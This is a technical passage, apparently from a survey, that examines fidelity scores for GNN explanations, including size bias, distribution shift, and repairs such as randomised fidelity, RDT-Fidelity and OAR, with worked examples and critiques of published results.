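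Averaging over sizes doesn't control for size if an explainer ignores the requested level. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) averages Fid_Δ over sparsity levels of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Its explainer, SeeExplainer, scored 87.7% on Mutagenicity with a GCN, while the best of six competitors, Eig-Search, scored 57.7%. But SeeExplainer picks the same subgraph at every level, so its average is one result counted five times. Eig-Search's subgraph changes with the requested size, and its score differed from its average by about 17 percentage points. SeeExplainer's near-zero variation, which Chen and colleagues call stability and count as a strength, follows directly from reusing the same subgraph.

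The sizes of SeeExplainer's subgraphs are not reported. The method keeps any group of nodes whose removal lowers the output by more than the average effect of deleting one edge. Removing a group with several edges could often exceed that average, so the subgraphs may well be large. Without their sizes, we can't tell how much of the 30-point lead comes from choosing better edges and how much from keeping more of them.

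### Averages over score thresholds

A different average appears in one of the broadest comparisons of explainers, which covers 12 explainers, eight GNN architectures and six datasets. Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, first filter out uninformative explanations and rescale the scores within each remaining one to the range from 0 to 1. They then cut the explanation at 99 thresholds, from 0.01 to 0.99, and average the results:

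$$F_{\mathrm{suf}} = \frac{1}{99}\sum_{k=1}^{99}\Big(f(G) - f\big(S_{k/100}\big)\Big)$$

Here $S_{k/100}$ is the subgraph left at threshold k/100, and f is the predicted probability. The removal score $F_{\mathrm{com}}$ is the same average, but with the complement of $S_{k/100}$ as the input.

These are thresholds on the scores, not on the size, and the same threshold can leave very different amounts of the graph. Suppose a graph has 11 edges, and the model outputs 0.9 if three particular edges are all present and 0.5 otherwise. Three explainers rank or score the edges as follows:

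| Scores given to the 11 edges | Edges kept | Average Fid− | Average Fid+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the three that matter, 0 for the rest | 3 at every threshold | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 for the three that matter, then 0.7 down to 0 | 1 to 10 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 1 for the three that matter and seven others, 0 for the last | 10 at every threshold | 0 | 0.40 |

The first two explainers rank the important edges equally well, but the second gets a lower average because its scores are spread out. The third marks almost the whole graph and ties with the first. So the average partly measures how an explainer distributes its scores, and an explainer can still gain by marking too much.

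Longa and colleagues aggregate the scores further before comparing explainers. For whole-graph classification, they combine the two averages into C with equal weights. For each dataset, they keep only the class that each explainer explains best on each architecture. They then rank the explainer-architecture pairs and average the ranks. An explainer that scores 0.9 on one class and 0.1 on the other therefore ranks above one that scores 0.8 on both. Ranking also makes a lead of 0.001 count as much as a lead of 0.3 if each makes a difference of one place.

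Their finding that GCNs are the easiest architecture to explain and GINs the hardest is based on these averaged ranks. Ranks based on agreement with a reference explanation gave the same overall result, so the finding isn't only a product of the fidelity score. But both sets of ranks keep only the best-explained class, so we can't tell much from the finding about how explainers do on the other classes. An appendix gives the separate values.

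For node classification, they use only the keep-only score, because removing the explanation might remove the node that the model has to classify. They rescale this score to n(1 − F_suf)/(2n − 1), where n is the number of classes. An explanation that includes everything has an F_suf of 0, so its rescaled score is 0.67 with two classes and 0.57 with four. A subgraph can score higher only if it makes the model more confident than the full graph does.

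### Comparing with random orders of the same length

A comparison with random deletions controls for size more directly. The count that Nerini and colleagues use, the number of edges one must delete before the prediction flips, needs no preset size. They reuse that number, K, in a second score called Pertinence. They delete K edges one at a time in the explanation's order, do the same in a random order, and count the steps at which the explanation's order leaves the lower output:

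$$p = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\big[C_{\mathrm{del}}(k) < C_{\mathrm{rand}}(k)\big]$$

$C_{\mathrm{del}}(k)$ and $C_{\mathrm{rand}}(k)$ are the model's outputs after k deletions in the explanation's order and in a random order. If the prediction flips after three deletions and the explanation's order is ahead at two of them, p is 2/3. Pertinence is the average of p over many random orders.

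Both orders have removed the same number of edges at every step, so an explainer gains nothing by marking more of the graph. But pertinence ignores the size of each lead, so being ahead by 0.01 counts the same as being ahead by 0.5. It also covers very few steps when the explanation is good. If the first deletion flips the prediction, K is 1 and each comparison has only one step.

### Why removal scores overlook irrelevant edges

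Fid+, a removal score, doesn't penalize explanations for including unneeded edges, so it doesn't offset the advantage of large explanations. Azzolin and colleagues prove this lack of penalty for Fid+, for the probability of necessity, and for randomized Fid+, which deletes each of the explanation's edges with a fixed probability instead of deleting them all.

Their example is a line of nodes, u₁ ← u₂ ← u₃ ← … ← uₙ, and a one-layer GNN that classifies u₁. With one layer, u₁ receives messages only from u₂, so only the edge between them matters. A perfect explanation contains just that edge, while a bad one contains the entire line. Deleting either explanation leaves u₁ with no incoming messages, so the model's output for u₁ and the Fid+ score are the same in both cases. For a definite subgraph, the probability of necessity is also the same.

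Randomized Fid+ seems as if it should do better, since it deletes only part of the explanation. But it decides on each edge independently. If the probability of deletion is 0.3, the edge between u₁ and u₂ disappears 30% of the time, whether the explanation has one edge or a thousand. With r relevant edges and a deletion probability q, the chance of deleting at least one of them is

$$1 - (1-q)^r$$

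which doesn't contain the number of irrelevant edges.

The argument assumes that each edge is either relevant or irrelevant by itself. Under the rule "A or B", adding B to an explanation that contains only A raises Fid+ from 0 to 1. So a rise in Fid+ as an explanation grows can mean the explanation now includes a second copy of the evidence. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it applies to edges that have no noticeable effect in any combination.

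### Deleting a fixed number of edges

Azzolin and colleagues repair the removal score by deleting exactly b edges, chosen at random from the explanation, and averaging the change in output over several draws. Irrelevant edges then dilute the explanation, because each one that gets deleted takes the place of an edge that might have mattered. If the explanation R has |R| edges and r of them are relevant, the chance of deleting at least one relevant edge is

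$$1 - \binom{|R|-r}{b}\Big/\binom{|R|}{b}$$

This falls as irrelevant edges are added, provided b stays the same. The table shows the chance for an explanation with five relevant edges under three ways of deleting:

| Edges in the explanation | Each edge deleted with probability 0.4 | 40% of the explanation deleted | Two edges deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
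| 20 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.19 |

b can't be a share of the explanation's own size, because a larger explanation would then lose more edges, which would almost cancel the dilution (middle column). Azzolin and colleagues found the same thing in a simulation with five relevant edges and budgets of 10%, 30% and 50%.

Tying b to the size of the input graph fails for another reason. In their example, only one of the explanation's two edges, e₁, is relevant. If b is 10% of the graph's edges, a graph with 10 edges loses one edge of the explanation, which is e₁ half the time. A graph with 20 edges loses both, including e₁. The explanation is equally good in both graphs, but its score depends on how many unrelated edges surround it.

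They therefore set b as a proportion of the average number of edges per graph in the dataset, so b is the same for every graph and explanation in that dataset. To test this fix, they trained GSAT on Motif2 and scored two explanations per graph, one with the top 30% of edges and one with the top 90%. They set b to 30% of the average number of edges and used a deletion probability of 0.3 for randomized Fid+. The scores are percentages averaged over five training seeds, and higher is better.

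| Score | Top 30% of edges | Top 90% of edges |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized Fid+ | 18 ± 2 | 21 ± 2 |
| Repaired score | 54 ± 4 | 34 ± 2 |

Randomized Fid+ slightly favors an explanation three times as large, while the repaired score penalizes it heavily. The pattern was similar for smaller values of b, another model (LECI) and a molecular dataset.

However, the budget b in this test is as large as a top-30% explanation of an average-sized graph. The repaired score then deletes that whole explanation, as Fid+ would, but only a third of the top-90% one. It can still distinguish those two sizes, but not two explanations that both have b edges or fewer, because it would delete both completely. A small b avoids this, and Azzolin and colleagues use 5% of the average graph size in their main experiments. Even so, deleting the same number of edges changes a small graph much more than a large one,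 which matters in datasets where graph sizes vary widely.

The repaired score also doesn't measure whether an explanation is complete. An explanation with a single edge that strongly affects the output would score very well, even if it left out four equally important edges. Azzolin and colleagues combine the repaired score with a sufficiency score for this reason, but they compute the combination for the top 30%, 60% and 90% of edges and report only the best of the three. The best size can differ between models, so two models with similar scores may have explanations of very different sizes.

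### Redundant explanations and human annotation

Tai and colleagues encountered the bias of Fid− while testing self-denoising, a method for removing unneeded edges from explanations. The method runs a self-explaining GNN a second time on its own explanation and lowers each edge's score in proportion to how much that score changed between the two runs. They expect edges with unstable scores to be mostly irrelevant.

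The table gives their results for GAT on Mutagenicity. Fid− is in label form, and AUC measures how well the edge scores rank the edges people marked as important above the others (50% is chance).

| Version of GAT | Average edge score | Fid− | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.66% | 0.37% | 91.71% |
| With self-denoising | 74.17% | 1.22% | 93.14% |
| Trained for consistency | 99.99% | 0.00% | 81.79% |
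| Trained for consistency, with a size penalty | 9.55% | 0.61% | 98.30% |

Self-denoising made the explanations smaller and closer to the human annotation, but Fid− got worse. Tai and colleagues argue that Fid− is biased toward redundant explanations, since extra edges help preserve a prediction and Fid− doesn't penalize them. The version with the best Fid− in the table has the worst AUC. The bias doesn't always determine the result, though. For SMGNN, a model that penalizes size from the start, self-denoising reduced the average edge score on the same dataset and also improved Fid− from 1.72% to 1.28%.

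They base their main conclusions on AUC because of this bias and because cut-down graphs can differ from the training data. On that measure, self-denoising improved the explanations in all 16 combinations of four models and four datasets they tested with a GIN backbone.

AUC doesn't reward marking everything, since giving every edge the same score results in 50%. But it depends only on the order of the scores, so it can miss the problem that led Tai and colleagues to distrust Fid−. A user would see the whole molecule marked in the explanation from the version of GAT with an average edge score of 99.99%, yet its AUC is still about 82%, because tiny differences between nearly identical scores are enough to rank the edges.

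The larger problem is that AUC measures plausibility. If a model relies on a shortcut and self-denoising suppresses the edges that reveal it, AUC goes up while the explanation becomes less faithful. Tai and colleagues answer that earlier work checked the annotations in all four datasets against the reasoning of self-explaining GNNs. That makes AUC a more reasonable choice, but it doesn't establish what each newly trained model relies on. One of the four datasets is BA-2Motifs, where Fontanesi and colleagues found a model that didn't seem to rely on the planted motif. AUC also can't be computed for the many real graphs that have no annotation.

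Fid− could have stayed in the comparison alongside a baseline of random masks with the same average edge score. GAT's 0.37% would be weak evidence that it had found the right edges if random masks averaging 89% also flipped fewer than 1% of predictions, and much stronger evidence if they flipped 20%, though the explanation is too large to be much use to a chemist.

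## Distribution shift and the repairs that leave the model unchanged

A GNN learns from whole graphs, but Fid+ and Fid− depend on its output for parts of graphs. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng et al.) illustrates the problem with MUTAG. The reference explanation for a mutagenic molecule is often its NO₂ group, which has only two edges, while the whole molecule may have 30. No training molecule looks like an isolated NO₂ group. If the probability of "mutagenic" falls when only the group remains, the group may be too little evidence for the model, or the model may be unreliable on inputs so unlike its training data. Researchers call this mismatch a distribution shift and the cut-down graphs out-of-distribution.

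For one MUTAG molecule, Zheng and colleagues scored the reference explanation and a deliberately bad one, which is ten edge changes away from the reference:

| Explanation | Fid+ | Fid− | Fid_Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.619 | 0.627 | −0.008 |
| Deliberately bad | 0.697 | −0.030 | 0.727 |

The bad explanation scores better on every measure. *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports the same kind of reversal on TR3, a set of 3,000 synthetic graphs that each consist of a tree with a house, a cycle or a crane attached. The model correctly classified one graph as "house", but gave that class a probability of only 0.21 when given the house alone, compared with 0.70 when given a less informative subgraph. The model answered "cycle" for many different subgraphs, so explainers of very different quality scored about 33%, which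 is what a constant answer would score if the three classes are equally common.

The shift can also raise a bad explanation's score. *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*, by Fang, Liu and colleagues, describes a molecule that is mutagenic because of its NH₂ group. Given only a carbon atom bonded to chlorine, which isn't mutagenic, the model still predicts "mutagenic", so the keep-only test gives the wrong fragment a good score. According to *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026), evaluations of GNN explanations still often neglect this problem.

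### Should answers on unfamiliar graphs count?

One view is that the model's outputs on out-of-distribution subgraphs should count towards the score, because they are real behaviour of the model. Fid− measures what the model does with the subgraph alone, whether or not that subgraph resembles the training data. Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2023) argue in *Zorro* that a proper explanation should preserve the prediction whatever the rest of the input contains. Azzolin and colleagues' definition of strict sufficiency also covers every change to the complement, however unrealistic.

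The opposing view is that these answers may not show what the model used on the original graph. Training teaches a model to give correct answers on graphs like those in the dataset, but it hardly constrains the output for an isolated NO₂ group. Two models could give the same output for every real molecule but different outputs for the fragment. Wu and colleagues therefore treat the shift as a confounder, meaning that the output on a subgraph depends on both the evidence it contains and how much it differs from the training graphs.

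An invented model shows why both views are partly right. It gives a molecule 5 points for an NO₂ group and 0.2 points for each atom, and predicts "mutagenic" above 8.5 points. If real molecules have 20 to 40 atoms, the atoms contribute 4 to 8 points, so a molecule passes the threshold only if it has the group. The isolated group has three atoms and gets 5.6 points, so the model predicts "not mutagenic" and Fid− in label form is 1. The group is indeed insufficient on its own, because the other atoms contribute to the total. But no realistic change to those atoms would alter the prediction, and a chemist who thought the poor Fid− meant that chemical evidence was missing would look for a second harmful group that the prediction doesn't depend on.

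I think outputs on realistic graphs are better evidence for a question about a real molecule. The output on the fragment is also relevant if the question is how the model handles arbitrary or hostile inputs.

Distribution shift can also be used to explain away any bad score. In the MUTAG example, the model may rely on something in the "bad" subgraph, since removing that subgraph lowers the probability more than removing the NO₂ group does, and keeping only that subgraph preserves the prediction. The three scores fit this reading as well as they fit a distribution shift. One way to check is to give the model other fragments of the same size. If they all produce the same answer, as many did on TR3, that answer probably reflects the size or shape of the input more than the evidence in it.

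A repair can change either the model or the graphs. According to Di Mauro and colleagues, GInX-Eval retrains the model on cut-down graphs and F-Fidelity fine-tunes it. The repairs below keep the trained model and test it on less unusual graphs, or at least on a wider range of graphs.

### An information-theoretic definition of a good explanation

Zheng and colleagues start by defining what a score should measure. An explainer Ψ maps each graph G to a subgraph Ψ(G), and it explains a model well if two conditions hold:

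$$I\big(\hat{Y};\, G \mid \mathbb{1}_{\Psi(G)}\big) \le \zeta \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\big|\Psi(G)\big| \le s$$

Here Ŷ is the model's prediction and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The condition after the bar means that the graph contains the explanation subgraph. The second inequality limits the average number of edges in the explanation to s.

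For an explanation consisting of an NO₂ group, the first inequality depends on the model's predictions for all molecules that contain the group, weighted by how often they occur. If the model predicts "mutagenic" for nearly all of them, the rest of the molecule adds almost no information about the prediction, and the mutual information is close to 0. If it predicts "mutagenic" for half of them, depending on the other atoms, the rest of the molecule adds 1 bit. Graphs that never occur have no weight, so the definition is consistent with the view that unfamiliar inputs should be discounted. If a model ignores its input, any explanation satisfies the first inequality, because the rest of the graph adds no information about the prediction.

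Zheng and colleagues define the same quantity for the true label and prove that the two versions come together as the model's errors vanish, provided that every graph containing an explanation subgraph has that same explanation. With two classes, if the model's error rate is ε, a subgraph that explains the model within ζ also explains the label within

$$\zeta + h(\varepsilon), \qquad h(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

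At an error rate of 5%, h(ε) is 0.29 bits. Their GCN for MUTAG misclassified 19% of the test molecules, which gives 0.70 bits. A two-class label carries at most 1 bit, so this bound is too loose to ensure that a subgraph that explains the label also explains that particular model.

Nobody can compute the mutual information for realistic graphs, because there are too many possible graphs. Practical scores are substitutes, and Zheng and colleagues call a score well-behaved if it ranks explanations in the same order as the mutual information would. They prove that Fid_Δ is well-behaved in an idealised setting where every graph on n nodes can occur (including every cut-down graph), edges are independent, the label depends only on whether one fixed motif is present, and the model is always right. In real datasets, however, a motif may never occur by itself, and a model that is accurate on typical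 graphs may not be accurate on atypical ones.

### A case where Fid_Δ misses the right explanation

Zheng and colleagues construct an example in which the model makes no errors but Fid_Δ still fails. In a version with specific numbers, each graph has 100 nodes, and each of the 4,950 pairs of nodes has an edge with probability 0.2, which gives about 990 edges. Some graphs also have a cycle through all 100 nodes, which reuses some of those edges and brings the total to about 1,070. The model outputs 1 if the cycle is present and the graph has at least 500 edges, and 0 otherwise. A full graph practically always has more than 500 edges, so the cycle alone decides the output on realistic inputs.

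The cycle should therefore be an excellent explanation. But it has only 100 edges, so the model outputs 0 when given the cycle alone, and Fid− is 1. Removing the cycle also changes the output to 0, so Fid+ is 1 and Fid_Δ is 0. A random selection of 600 edges almost certainly gets the same scores, because it includes some of the cycle's edges and misses others, so neither the selection nor its complement contains the whole cycle.

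The paper gives the random selection a score of 2q − 1, where q is the share of graphs with the cycle, and concludes that the random selection beats the correct explanation when q is above one half. This doesn't seem to follow from the definitions, because both drops are practically always 1 on graphs with the cycle and 0 on graphs without it. But even a tie between the correct explanation and a random one shows that Fid_Δ fails.

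### Deleting only some of the edges

The repair by Zheng and colleagues keeps the changed graphs closer to the original. Let $E_\alpha$ select each edge independently with probability α. The randomised scores are

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = \mathbb{E}\Big[f(G)_y - f\big(G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(S)\big)_y\Big] \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = \mathbb{E}\Big[f(G)_y - f\big(S \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus S)\big)_y\Big]$$

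where S is the explanation subgraph and y is the graph's label. The removal score deletes a share α₁ of the explanation's edges on average. The keep-only score keeps the whole explanation and a share α₂ of the complement. The paper calls α an "erasure probability", which is confusing, because $E_\alpha$ includes an edge with probability α.

With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, the removal test deletes the whole explanation and the keep-only test deletes the whole complement, so the scores are the ordinary Fid+ and Fid−. With α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1, neither test deletes anything. The model receives the original graph each time, so there is no distribution shift, but every explanation scores 0 on both tests. A useful setting has to be between these extremes, and Zheng and colleagues use α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.9.

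In the cycle example, deleting each of the cycle's 100 edges with probability 0.1 breaks the cycle almost every time. Keeping the cycle and 90% of the other edges leaves about 973 edges, well above the model's limit of 500. The table compares the two explanations with a third that contains the cycle and 500 unnecessary edges.

| Explanation | Ordinary Fid_Δ | Randomised Fid+ | Randomised Fid− | Randomised Fid_Δ |
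|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cycle (100 edges) | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Random selection (600 edges) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| The cycle and 500 other edges | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The randomised version distinguishes the cycle from the random selection but not from the explanation six times its size, because it is insensitive to irrelevant edges, as Azzolin and colleagues proved.

Zheng and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for a wider range of tasks in which each class has a motif. They assume that a model agrees with the best possible classifier with probability $(1/(d+1))^\delta$ on a graph that is d edge changes away from a typical one. With δ = 0.5, for example, the probability is 50% at three changes and 20% at 24. Under further conditions, including that the number of deletions is small compared with the size of the graph, they derive a lower bound on the randomised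 Fid_Δ that rises as an explainer finds the motif more often. However, a rising lower bound doesn't guarantee that the score rises, so the proof is weaker than their claim that the score is well-behaved.

They checked the size of the shift on BA-2Motifs with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each graph's table of edges into two numbers and reconstructs the table from them. On a plot of these numbers, the isolated motifs and their complements were clearly separated from the original graphs, while graphs made with α₁ = 0.1 or α₂ = 0.9 overlapped the originals. This supports the choice of small deletions, although two graphs with similar edges can still produce quite different internal values in a GNN.

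### Testing the scores on degraded reference explanations

To test the randomised scores, Zheng and colleagues degraded the reference motifs from four datasets by deleting 0%, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of a motif's edges and adding the same percentages of the other edges. For each combination, they made ten candidate explanations and averaged the scores, using 50 random samples for each randomised score. They measured the rank correlation between each score and the edit distance to the reference. The ideal correlation is −1 for Fid+ and Fid_Δ, and 1 for Fid−. The table lists the three ordinary scores first, then the three randomised ones.

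| Model | Dataset | Fid+ | Fid− | Fid_Δ | Randomised Fid+ | Randomised Fid− | Randomised Fid_Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.210 | 0.105 | −0.990 | 0.990 | −0.990 |
| GCN | Tree-Grid | 0.095 | 0.457 | −0.781 | −1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 |
| GCN | BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | 0.819 | −0.990 | −1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 |
| GCN | MUTAG | −0.190 | −0.276 | −0.105 | −1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 |
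| GIN | MUTAG | −1.000 | 0.886 | −0.990 | −1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 |
| GIN | Tree-Grid | 1.000 | −1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.993 | 1.000 |

For the GCN, the improvement is large on every dataset except BA-2Motifs, where the ordinary scores already worked. On MUTAG, the ordinary scores nearly fail for the GCN but do well for the GIN, so the amount of harmful shift depends on the model as well as the dataset.

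Because larger explanations get better fidelity scores anyway, Zheng and colleagues computed a separate correlation for each share of added edges, across six levels of missing motif edges, and then averaged the correlations. A perfect result therefore means that the score gets worse as more of the motif goes missing, not that it can detect unnecessary edges.

All the scores fail for the GIN on Tree-Grid, ranking the degraded explanations almost perfectly backwards. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this GIN generalises poorly because the architecture was designed for classifying whole graphs. But it classified 97% of the test nodes correctly, compared with 94% for the GCN, which is hard to reconcile with poor generalisation. Zheng and colleagues take accuracy as a sign that their models use the motifs, but this GIN may rely on something other than the full grid, as a model in Fontanesi and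 colleagues' study seemed to do on BA-2Motifs. If so, the scores might be correct even though they differ from the reference.

The choice of α also matters a lot. With the GCN on Tree-Cycles, the correlation for randomised Fid+ turned positive once α₁ was above 0.2. Users can find a setting that works if they have a reference explanation. Otherwise, they have to trust that 0.1 and 0.9 suit a new dataset. The number of random samples matters less, as the average scores were stable between 10 and 100 samples. With 50 samples, scoring the references took 4 to 17 times as long as with the ordinary scores, rising from 57 to 302 seconds for the GCN on MUTAG.

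### Does deleting a tenth of the edges still test necessity?

If α₁ is small, most samples with any deletion lose only one edge that matters. The removal score is then approximately

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} \approx \alpha_1 \sum_{e \in S} \big(f(G)_y - f(G \setminus e)_y\big)$$

which is α₁ times the summed effects of deleting the explanation's edges one at a time. This measures how sensitive the prediction is to individual edges while nearly everything else is still there. Necessity in the usual sense is about whether the prediction survives without the whole subgraph.

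The difference is greatest when a graph contains redundant evidence. Suppose an explanation contains motifs A and B, each with six edges, and losing any edge breaks a motif. Ordinary Fid+ is 1 whether the model's rule is "A or B" or "A and B". With α₁ = 0.1, each motif breaks with probability 1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47. Under "A or B", the output changes only if both motifs break, so the score is 0.22. Under "A and B", one broken motif is enough, so the score is 0.72. The randomised score therefore distinguishes the two rules, which ordinary Fid+ can't do, but its low value under "A or B" could lead a reader to underestimate how much the model depends on the two motifs together.

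Small explanations are also a practical problem because most samples leave them intact. If the explanation is a two-edge NO₂ group, independent deletions at a rate of 0.1 leave both edges in place 81% of the time, so only about ten of the 50 samples remove any of it. In the MUTAG example with the deliberately bad explanation, the randomised Fid+ was 0.092 for the reference and 0.056 for the bad explanation, and the randomised Fid− was 0.303 and 0.352 respectively. The reference now scores better on both measures, but by small margins. Fid_Δ is negative for both explanations (−0.211 and −0.296) because deleting a tenth of the complement changes the model's output more than deleting a tenth of the explanation.

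The keep-only score with α₂ = 0.9 is a similarly limited test of sufficiency. Even an empty explanation leaves the model with about 90% of the graph, so a low score may only mean that the model tolerates losing a small part of it. Scoring an empty explanation the same way gives a baseline for comparison.

### Random features in the complement

RDT-Fidelity, which *BAGEL* also uses, comes from *Zorro*, and its name refers to rate-distortion theory, the study of how much a signal can be compressed without losing what matters. Funke and colleagues leave every edge in place and randomise the node features outside the explanation:

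$$X_S = X \odot M + Z \odot (1 - M) \qquad\quad \mathrm{RDT}(S) = P\big(\hat{y}(X_S) = \hat{y}(X)\big)$$

X is the table of node features, and M is 1 for the entries in the explanation and 0 for the rest. Z contains random values, drawn for each feature from the values it takes in the dataset. In practice, the test draws 100 versions of Z and counts how often the model makes its original prediction.

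The motivating example for RDT-Fidelity is a model that outputs 1 if the features of four nodes add up to at least 0. Setting features to zero makes an empty explanation look perfect, because four zeros add up to 0. Suppose the features are whole numbers from −2 to 3, all equally likely. With random values for all four nodes, the model outputs 1 76% of the time, so the empty explanation's RDT-Fidelity is 0.76. Keeping one node with the value 3 raises it to 0.95.

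Funke and colleagues compared explainers on 300 nodes from each of three citation networks. For a GCN on one of them, Cora, GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer both preserved 89% of predictions when everything outside the explanation was set to zero. With random values instead, PGM-Explainer preserved 84% and GNNExplainer 71%, a 13-point difference that the zero baseline alone did not show. Zorro, their own explainer, reached 97%, but this lead is expected because Zorro searches for explanations that score high on this measure, RDT-Fidelity.

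Random features don't solve distribution shift, because independent draws can produce combinations that no real paper has, even though each value comes from the data. Funke and colleagues accept this because they want explanations that hold for many different inputs. The method also can't test structural explanations on a dataset like BA-2Motifs, where every node has the same features. The random draws change nothing there, so even an empty explanation scores 1.

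The cost is 100 runs of the model for each explanation, with no further training.

### Filling the complement with a generative model

Instead of random values, Wu and colleagues use a generative model to build plausible graphs around the explanation. They describe the result as a causal effect, with S as the explanation subgraph and G* as a completed graph:

$$P\big(Y \mid do(S)\big) = \sum_{G^*} P(G^* \mid S) \sum_{S'} P(Y \mid G^*, S')\,P(S')$$

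This is a front-door adjustment, which estimates a causal effect through an intermediate variable, here the completed graph, when a confounder can't be measured. But a fixed GNN's output on a completed graph G* doesn't depend on which subgraph S′ the generator started from. The inner sum is therefore the GNN's output on G*, and the formula reduces to the average output over the completed graphs.

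The generator is an autoencoder that represents each node as a random vector and predicts which pairs of nodes should have an edge. During training, a second network is trained to distinguish the generator's graphs from real ones, and an extra objective makes the generator learn patterns typical of each class. For one film review, the subgraph contained the word "weak" and a link between "n't" and "funny". Given this subgraph alone, the GNN assigned the correct class, "negative", a probability of 0.385. The deconfounded score, from 50 completed graphs, was 0.913.

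Wu and colleagues then ranked six explainers by the keep-only output and by their new score, and compared both rankings with a reference ranking. With the new score, the rank correlation rose from 0.011 to 0.943 on TR3 and from −0.142 to 0.943 on MNIST superpixels, where each graph represents an image of a digit. On film reviews, where 70 volunteers provided the reference ranking, it rose only from 0.657 to 0.714.

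Some of the scores behind these correlations were very close. On the digits, GNNExplainer had the highest precision, with 57.75% of its edges in the reference, and PGM-Explainer had the lowest, with 2.31%. Their deconfounded scores were only 1.5 points apart, at 12.27% and 10.77%, with the other four explainers in between. The scores put the explainers in nearly the right order, but that order depended on differences of a point or less. For individual GNNExplainer explanations on the same dataset, the correlation between score and precision rose from −0.11 to 0.17, which is still weak.

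On TR3, the GNN's average score was 0.958 for full graphs, 0.438 for isolated reference motifs and 0.603 for completed graphs, so the generator closed only about a third of the gap. The generator can add edges only between nodes that are already in the explanation. Given the three atoms of an NO₂ group, it couldn't restore the carbon ring, and the result would still look nothing like a MUTAG molecule.

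A better generator would reduce that problem but could make another one worse. Fang and colleagues point out that molecules with chlorine in the Mutagenicity dataset also carry an NH₂ group. A generator trained on them may add NH₂ when it completes a fragment that contains chlorine. The GNN then predicts "mutagenic" because of the NH₂, but the score attributes the prediction to the chlorine. Realistic completions can therefore make the score reflect correlations in the data, when it is supposed to describe the model.

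### Small changes, weighted by how typical the graph is

Fang and colleagues propose a score called OAR, for OOD-resistant adversarial robustness. Their starting point is the smallest number of edge changes outside the explanation that would flip the prediction. If the explanation contains the important evidence, flipping the prediction should take many changes. But finding the smallest number is difficult, and there may be no set of changes that works. OAR therefore makes random changes of a fixed size and measures the output:

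1. Train a graph autoencoder on the dataset.
2. Keep the explanation fixed and randomly delete edges from the complement. The number of deletions is a set share of the edges in the whole graph.
3. Run the GNN on each changed graph, and record how poorly the autoencoder reconstructs it.
4. Average the GNN's outputs, giving more weight to graphs that the autoencoder reconstructs well.

In symbols, for changed graphs $G'_i$ with reconstruction losses $L_i$,

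$$\mathrm{OAR}(S) = \sum_i w_i\, f(G'_i)_c, \qquad w_i = \frac{1/L_i}{\sum_j 1/L_j}$$

where c is the originally predicted class. Suppose three changed graphs have outputs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 and losses of 1, 1 and 4. The strange third graph gets a weight of only 1/9, and OAR is 0.78, compared with a plain average of 0.63.

SimOAR, the simplified version, omits the autoencoder, deletes only a small share of the graph outside the explanation, and takes the plain average. This is close to the randomised Fid− of Zheng and colleagues with a high α₂. Both OAR and SimOAR test only sufficiency, and both give the best possible score to an explanation that contains the whole graph, because nothing outside it is left to change.

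Fang and colleagues ranked six explainers on four datasets and compared the rankings with those based on recall, the share of reference edges that an explanation includes. The published values match the share of the 15 explainer pairs ranked in the same order by a score and by recall, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Score | BA3 | TR3 | MNIST superpixels | MUTAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
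| Keep-only output | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Generative filling | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| OAR | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| SimOAR | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

Some of the printed ranks don't match the printed scores. Recounting the pairs changes five of the 16 values, each by one pair, and puts SimOAR ahead of OAR on the digits dataset. OAR and SimOAR still clearly beat the other two methods on every dataset except MUTAG, where SimOAR leads the keep-only output by one pair.

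Generative filling does much worse here than in the original experiments, even though three researchers worked on both papers. On the digits, it ranks GNNExplainer last instead of first. The results aren't directly comparable, because the papers used different GNNs and partly different explainers, and one measured precision while the other measured recall. But they suggest the earlier correlation of 0.943 doesn't carry over reliably to a new set of explainers.

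The case for OAR is also weaker outside whole-graph classification. On four node-classification datasets, its agreement with recall for individual explanations was between 0.44 and 0.56, compared with 0.30 to 0.41 for the keep-only output. The paper again defines agreement as the share of pairs that both measures put in the same order, so OAR is close to the 0.5 expected by chance if there were no ties.

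Computing the keep-only output took 0.10 to 0.15 milliseconds per graph, compared with 0.65 to 1.03 for SimOAR, 1.16 to 1.78 for OAR and 1.60 to 2.12 for generative filling. Training the autoencoder can be the slowest part of OAR, and took 93.7% of the total time on the 70,000 digit graphs. The autoencoder also adds a second opaque model to the evaluation, and it generally gives similar weights to graphs with the same number of deletions. For these reasons, Fang and colleagues recommend SimOAR over OAR.

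## Repairs that retrain or fine-tune the model

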